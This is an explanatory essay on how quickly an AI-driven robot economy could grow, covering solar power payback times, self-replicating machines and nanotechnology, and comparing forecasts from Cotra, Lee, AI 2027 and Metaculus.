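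Cheap robot labour would also make it worthwhile to use more labour and less machinery. In Binder's calculation, robots and computing cost about 8% of the wages they replace. He estimates the size of the shift towards labour from how companies have responded to small wage changes, but warns against taking the result too seriously, because the fall in labour costs would be far larger than any in the data.

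Older production methods offer more direct evidence. The fastest possible growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machinery. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may need less capital per ton than a 2017 mill with five. Once robots can do the work of those fifty people, the older mill is the better choice for fast growth.

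Binder therefore lets a computer choose among American methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare across the years. Each method comes with all its original suppliers, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses construction and law firms from 1972. Heavy industry mostly reverts to methods from the earliest years, while much of the machinery is made with methods from 1987.

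| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 |
| Without offices and other costs of human workers | 0.88 | 9 |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 |
| Without human costs, using older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.5 |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 |

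Older methods would require many more robots, and probably more dexterous ones, because workers in 1947 did by hand much of what machines do now. These methods would therefore help only after industry had solved its early shortages of robots and precision gears. Some of the machinery added since 1947 also reduces pollution, and a government might not want to give that machinery up.

These rates assume that owners reinvest everything. With the saving behaviour assumed in Binder's main estimate, the doubling time would be roughly 7 to 14 months.

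### How fast power could multiply

An economy powered by today's solar panels could double at most about once every 13 months, because the panels have a 19-month payback time. To double every four to eight months, an economy would have to burn fossil fuels or build much lighter solar panels.

In the fourth part of the account, Binder designs such panels. A typical panel has to last about 25 years outdoors, and most of its mass is there for durability, but Binder's has to last only one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting that farmers spread over soil, with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A machine rolls it out and staples it to the ground. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust, supply power at night.

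With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it. Today's panels take about a year. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time to get them running, and finds that the power supply could double every 16 days at the fastest. Other versions, with shorter lines or no batteries, give 9 to 23 days.

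Most of the gain comes from using less material rather than from making each kilogram with less energy, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy. Even if every material took the least energy that physics allows, the energy payback time would fall only from ten days to about three.

A commenter on Forethought's note doubted that very light panels would be useful, since panels on Earth must survive windstorms. Binder tries to meet this objection with protective layers and steel staples, but nobody has tested the design. Its battery catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours, but not for a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the absorbing layers need, would run out at around 100 trillion watts, or five to six times the world's present power use. Binder suggests taking iodine from seawater and using absorbers without caesium.

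The 16 days are a limit for the power system rather than a forecast for the economy, because cheap power would leave other limits in place. With Binder's 2017 tables and no building delays, making all energy free raises the economy's fastest growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then hold growth back. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be even harder to speed up because their supply chains are so long.

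### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

If a robot arm is shrunk to a tenth of its length, its tip moves at about the same speed but travels only a tenth as far in each motion, so the arm can make about ten times as many motions per second. Smaller objects also have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can absorb materials and lose heat faster.

Freitas and Merkle compared replication times for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of which existed only as designs. The trend is

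t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M is the replicator's mass in kilograms. A one-kilogram replicator would take about seven months to copy itself, and one with a ten-thousandth of the mass would take a tenth as long. The trend is rough for machines. It gives ten years for NASA's proposed 100-tonne lunar factory, which the designers expected to copy itself in one. Freitas and Merkle also note that simple mechanical systems may follow a different power of mass from living things.

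Factories can be made moderately smaller without nanotechnology. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and automated machine tools. The designer estimates that running a machine shop day and night, using shorter-lived equipment and making everything five times smaller would cut the time it takes to copy itself from about a year to about five weeks.

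A shop one-fifth as long, wide and tall as the original has 1/125 of the mass. It would take seven doublings, or about 35 weeks, to grow into shops with the same total mass as the original, which is still less than the year a full-size shop would need to make its first copy. But ovens and electric motors gain less from being small, and the tiny machines would eventually have to be used to make full-size goods.

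### What living things show

Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an industrial economy. Forethought therefore looks at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double in number in a few days or less, because they mature in a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Rats take about six weeks in good conditions. On this basis, Forethought suggests that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

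Forethought's note calls this an upper bound on speed. In the discussion under the note, a reader objected that evolution would not necessarily have found the fastest possible design, and Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might do better than evolution, but a machine that copied itself as fast as a fruit fly might be unable to make everything else an economy needs. An AI also couldn't give flies arbitrary instructions, because they have no programming language.

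Another commenter pointed out that animals eat materials that other organisms have already made. The commenter estimated that an animal therefore uses about 1 megajoule per kilogram of growth, while industry uses about 100 to turn rock into machinery. Davidson replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, makes its own food and still doubles within days. The commenter answered that duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it never has to purify rock.

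Duckweed shows that rapid growth is possible without ready-made food, but it grows from a few common elements, while chips, magnets and motors need many others that come from ore. Rats and flies are therefore weak evidence that a whole industrial system could double as quickly as they do.

One reader suggested combining the fast reproduction of insects with the strength of larger bodies. AI would design fly-sized organisms that doubled in number every two days and then merged into 100-kilogram "biorobots". One gram of these organisms would double 50 times in 100 days, producing enough mass for 10 billion biorobots. Davidson doubted this because metamorphosis changes one animal's body rather than joining millions of animals together. Larger and more complex organisms also reproduce more slowly, which suggests that fast reproduction and ability are hard to combine.

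### The case for and against nanotechnology

Forethought's podcast calls the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing", in which machines would build things by putting individual atoms or molecules in chosen places. The case for it starts with a 1959 speech in which, as Freitas and Merkle recount, the physicist Richard Feynman said he knew of no physical principle that ruled out arranging matter atom by atom. Drexler analysed such machines in detail in the 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Living cells also show that molecular machinery can copy itself.

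Freitas and Merkle consider machines that copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. Such machines could multiply a millionfold in 20 doublings, or less than six hours. Their book gives about two and a half days, apparently because of an extra factor of ten. They expect the best designs could eventually be 10 to 100 times as efficient as living things of the same size. However, their design for a molecular assembler would copy itself about 1,000 times more slowly than the biological trend for its size, though still ten times as fast as ordinary industrial machinery.

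Cells are good evidence that machines could copy themselves quickly, but much weaker evidence that machines could build arbitrary structures. Cells make a limited range of materials, mostly in water and at mild temperatures. A machine that could also make steel beams, magnets and computer chips from rock would have to do far more than any cell does.

The commenter who raised the problem of ore argues that crowding would remove some of the advantage of small size. A single tiny machine loses heat easily, but a large pile of them can lose it only through the pile's surface. A self-copying machine also has to carry its own factory, whereas an excavator can devote nearly all its mass to digging because other machines make its fuel and spare parts. These objections suggest that tiny machines would work best alongside large ones, perhaps making thin films, chips and chemicals, but they don't rule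 out nanotechnology.

Freitas and Merkle warn that small replicators could produce offspring up to a million times faster than large ones. This would give them many more chances to evolve in unintended ways if their design allowed copying errors to survive.

### Whether AI could skip the robot economy

Some readers of Forethought's note think that superintelligence would not need a robot economy to reach nanotechnology. One of them suspects it might need only one laboratory and a few days. Large robots would then matter little, because tiny machines could multiply much faster.

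Another reader replied that AI might first need far more computing power to simulate its designs, which would require a larger chip industry. The first reader answered that even clumsy nanotechnology would solve this problem. It might work only in a vacuum at very low temperatures, but once it had copied itself enough to fill a beaker, it could run a billion experiments at once, so AI would have less need for simulations.

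This answer helps only after the first replicator works. Until then, AI would depend on ordinary laboratory equipment. The figure of a few days is a guess with no supporting calculation. A robot economy could shorten the search by supplying more laboratories, instruments and chips. The robot stage seems more likely to come before nanotechnology for the expert-level AI that Forethought assumes, but the order is uncertain for much more capable AI.

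Even with nanotechnology, Binder calculates that the solar power supply would take weeks to double if the machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country. If they did everything where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

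## Forecasts of when it could begin

Most of the calculations so far assume that machines can already do all the work. Forecasts of when that will be true differ by decades, partly because they are about different milestones. Five are easy to confuse:

- Robots can do most manual jobs as well and as cheaply as people.
- Millions of these robots are at work.
- The supply chain that makes them needs no people.
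- Physical output doubles within a year or two for the first time.
- World output, as GDP measures it, grows by 30% a year.

These milestones need not come in this order or close together. A company could use ten machines in a laboratory to show that robots can do most manual jobs. Output could start doubling quickly while the supply chain still needed people, and GDP might never grow by 30% a year even if factories doubled every year. Fast growth in a small industry, such as humanoid robot production today, is not an industrial explosion.

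### Why the intelligence explosion would probably come first

Forethought expects AI to speed up AI research before it speeds up factories, because cognitive work is easier to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than manual work. It also leaves records in documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Software research happens entirely on computers, which avoids many of the practical problems of the physical world.

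Forethought also expects the industrial explosion to be slower at first. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, so the AI work a dollar buys doubles every eight months or less. Forethought thinks robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, though this range is partly a guess. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system, so each turn of the robot loop takes longer. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was strong, which suggests that robots could multiply faster than they have so far.

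These are good reasons to expect the intelligence explosion to start first, but they don't show how long the gap would be. Very capable AI could shorten it by designing better robots. The industrial explosion could also start without an intelligence explosion, if AI research hit diminishing returns soon after AGI but robots kept improving.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Cotra forecasts when AI will become self-sufficient, which corresponds to a supply chain that needs no people. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The ten-year forecast means that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running and expanding for centuries. In Asterisk, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50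 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree much less about AI itself. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Most of their disagreement is about how soon capable robots would follow. Cotra thinks poor control is the main problem with today's robots, while Lee also expects hands, batteries and durability to take a long time. Lee thinks that even after somebody built a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

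They also disagree about how quickly industry would adopt working robots. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and they could buy or replace suppliers that moved too slowly. Lee expects delays, based on reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which were adopted slowly. But the companies making them didn't have AGI to help, and their products couldn't earn as much as a robot that replaced factory workers.

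The forecasts also differ because Cotra's includes the possibility of another route to self-sufficiency, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some workable route, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

Lee's long median is not a forecast of when an industrial explosion would begin, because much of it reflects scattered tasks that robots might never quite take over. People could keep doing those tasks while output doubled. He expects that AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people affordably.

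### Signs that would change their minds

Cotra wants charts of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. She also asks whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows, rather than missing knowledge. She would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer if general-purpose robot control made no progress in the next two or three years.

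Cotra would also count the people the AI industry and its suppliers could not operate without. She guesses that tens of millions are needed today. A fall in that number would show progress even if specialised machines caused most of it. She expects a confusing period near the end, when people still do odd jobs and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace them.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. He focuses more on humanoids than Cotra does because he expects companies to pair specialised robots with people who carry parts and fix breakdowns. If robotics advanced rapidly but few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable robots would persuade him he was wrong, even if their hands were poor.

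Evidence on these signs from 2026 is mixed. Humanoid shipments grew fast and robot control improved, but few of the robots went to factories, and there was much less evidence of progress on durability.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario with Kokotajlo as lead author, gives much earlier dates. AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in September 2027 and is far beyond people in every field by mid-2028. The United States and China then create special economic zones, where they waive most rules and AI directs human workers in building factories. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. Their economy could double in about a year on its own, but it doubles faster because it can buy materials and old equipment from the human economy. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

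The scenario assumes that superintelligence converts factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. It supports the doubling time by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it produces. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and weighs well under a million tons itself, according to an estimate based on the Empire State Building's weight per square foot. This comparison is weak evidence because it leaves out the plant's suppliers.

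A million robots a month would be nearly 190 times the rate at which makers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. To reach that rate by the end of 2028, production would have to double every four months or less. It now doubles about every seven months. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 under human management. The scenario reaches a higher rate two years earlier, and superintelligent management would have to account for the faster growth.

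Not everyone who wrote *AI 2027* expected events to move this fast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication, the team's forecasts were later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a further delay, with AI expected to code by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

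Their dates have since moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated it at 70–90%.

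The latest revision came in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

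These revisions concern coding and AI research, not factories. In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month 15 months after AI overtakes human researchers. If AI overtook them during 2027 and the interval stayed the same, production would reach that rate between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But faster progress in software is only weak evidence for such a short interval, because its length depends mostly on how quickly people can build gear factories and fix the robots' fragile hands.

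### What forecasters expect of robots

Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecaster exmateriae posted them. In December 2026, the estimate for when general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house by themselves was August 2032. Forecasters also gave an 80% chance that a state or organisation would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. Only 16 people had answered the question about houses, and 31 the one about the project.

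On other Metaculus questions, forecasters give similar dates for simpler abilities. Their estimate for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. By July 2026, they gave a 74% chance that before 2030 a general-purpose robot costing under $20,000 would be able to learn new tasks from video, up from 45% in October 2025.

Forecasters expect tasks that demand great reliability to come later. In October 2025, they expected a reliable general household robot in 2032, but Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) gave 2041 for one that could safely change a baby's nappy. Factories could expand without that skill, but the gap suggests that robots can first succeed at a type of work many years before people trust them to do all of it.

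Forecasts of robot numbers agree less. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those years would bring the total to about 2.4 million. The estimate for Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was about 3.5 million sold before 2031 for household work alone. The bank's figure for 2026 looks too high, since Counterpoint's counts suggest about 54,000. Both forecasts put millions of humanoids in use by around 2030, but both could come true without those humanoids replacing factory workers.

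Hardly anyone has forecast the later milestones directly. Metaculus' *When will the market for industrial robots reach $100 trillion in size?* (2024) comes close, because $100 trillion is roughly the size of today's world economy. In 2025, the estimate was October 2040, based on only five forecasters.

### Adding up the stages

Adding the lengths of four stages gives a rough date. The stages are the wait for AGI, the lag until robots can do most manual jobs, the increase in production until a few million of these robots are at work, and the first doubling of physical output.

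An optimist might put AGI at the start of 2028, soon after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers. *AI 2027* suggests about a year each for the lag and the ramp. In Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling takes about two and a half years if plants run day and night and open without delay.

Most of the sceptic's figures come from Lee's views. The sceptic assumes AGI arrives in 2036, ten years after the debate. If the number of robots grew at a constant percentage rate from 1,000 prototypes to 300 million over 15 years, it would pass 3 million after about ten. Lee gives no figure for the lag, but subtracting ten years for AGI and 15 for the full expansion from his 50-year median leaves 25 years. The table uses 20 because some of those 25 years are for the last human tasks, which an industrial explosion could leave to people. The first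 doubling takes six years, the slow end of Binder's results with today's building times.

| Stage | Optimist | Sceptic | Years the sceptic adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Start of 2028 | Start of 2036 | 8 |
| Lag until robots can do most manual jobs | 1 year | 20 years | 19 |
| Ramp to a few million robots at work | 1 year | 10 years | 9 |
| First doubling of physical output | 2.5 years | 6 years | 3.5 |
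| Output has doubled | Mid-2032 | Start of 2072 | 39.5 |

The first doubling would therefore begin in 2030 for the optimist and in 2066 for the sceptic. The dexterity lag accounts for almost half of the difference, but it is the least certain figure in the table. If the sceptic's lag were ten years, the first doubling would begin in 2062, and AGI, the lag and the ramp would each account for eight or nine years of the difference.

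Adding the stages together also assumes that each one starts only after the previous one ends. Robots are already improving and their makers expanding, so some of the work will be done before AGI arrives. Cotra's ten-year forecast relies on companies automating physical and cognitive work in parallel. If robots could do most manual jobs as soon as AGI arrived, the sceptic's date would move from 2072 to 2052. The total is also somewhat too long because Binder's transition model starts with almost no robots, so it already includes part of the ramp-up.

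Recent evidence has mostly affected the date of AGI. In March 2026, Metaculus' estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was September 2032, between the optimist's date and the sceptic's. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI researchers and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting world events) had both expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. This is a reason to prefer the earlier dates for AGI, but not to assume robots will catch up within a year.

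Governments could also delay the first stage. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A ten-year delay to AGI would move the final date by more than the gap between the optimist's and the sceptic's dates for AGI.

With intermediate figures, the first doubling would end in the early 2040s. For example, if AGI arrived in 2030, the first doubling would end in mid-2042 after a five-year lag, a three-year ramp and a doubling time of four and a half years. Studies of factories and supply chains give some support for the ramp and doubling times, but the five-year lag is a guess.
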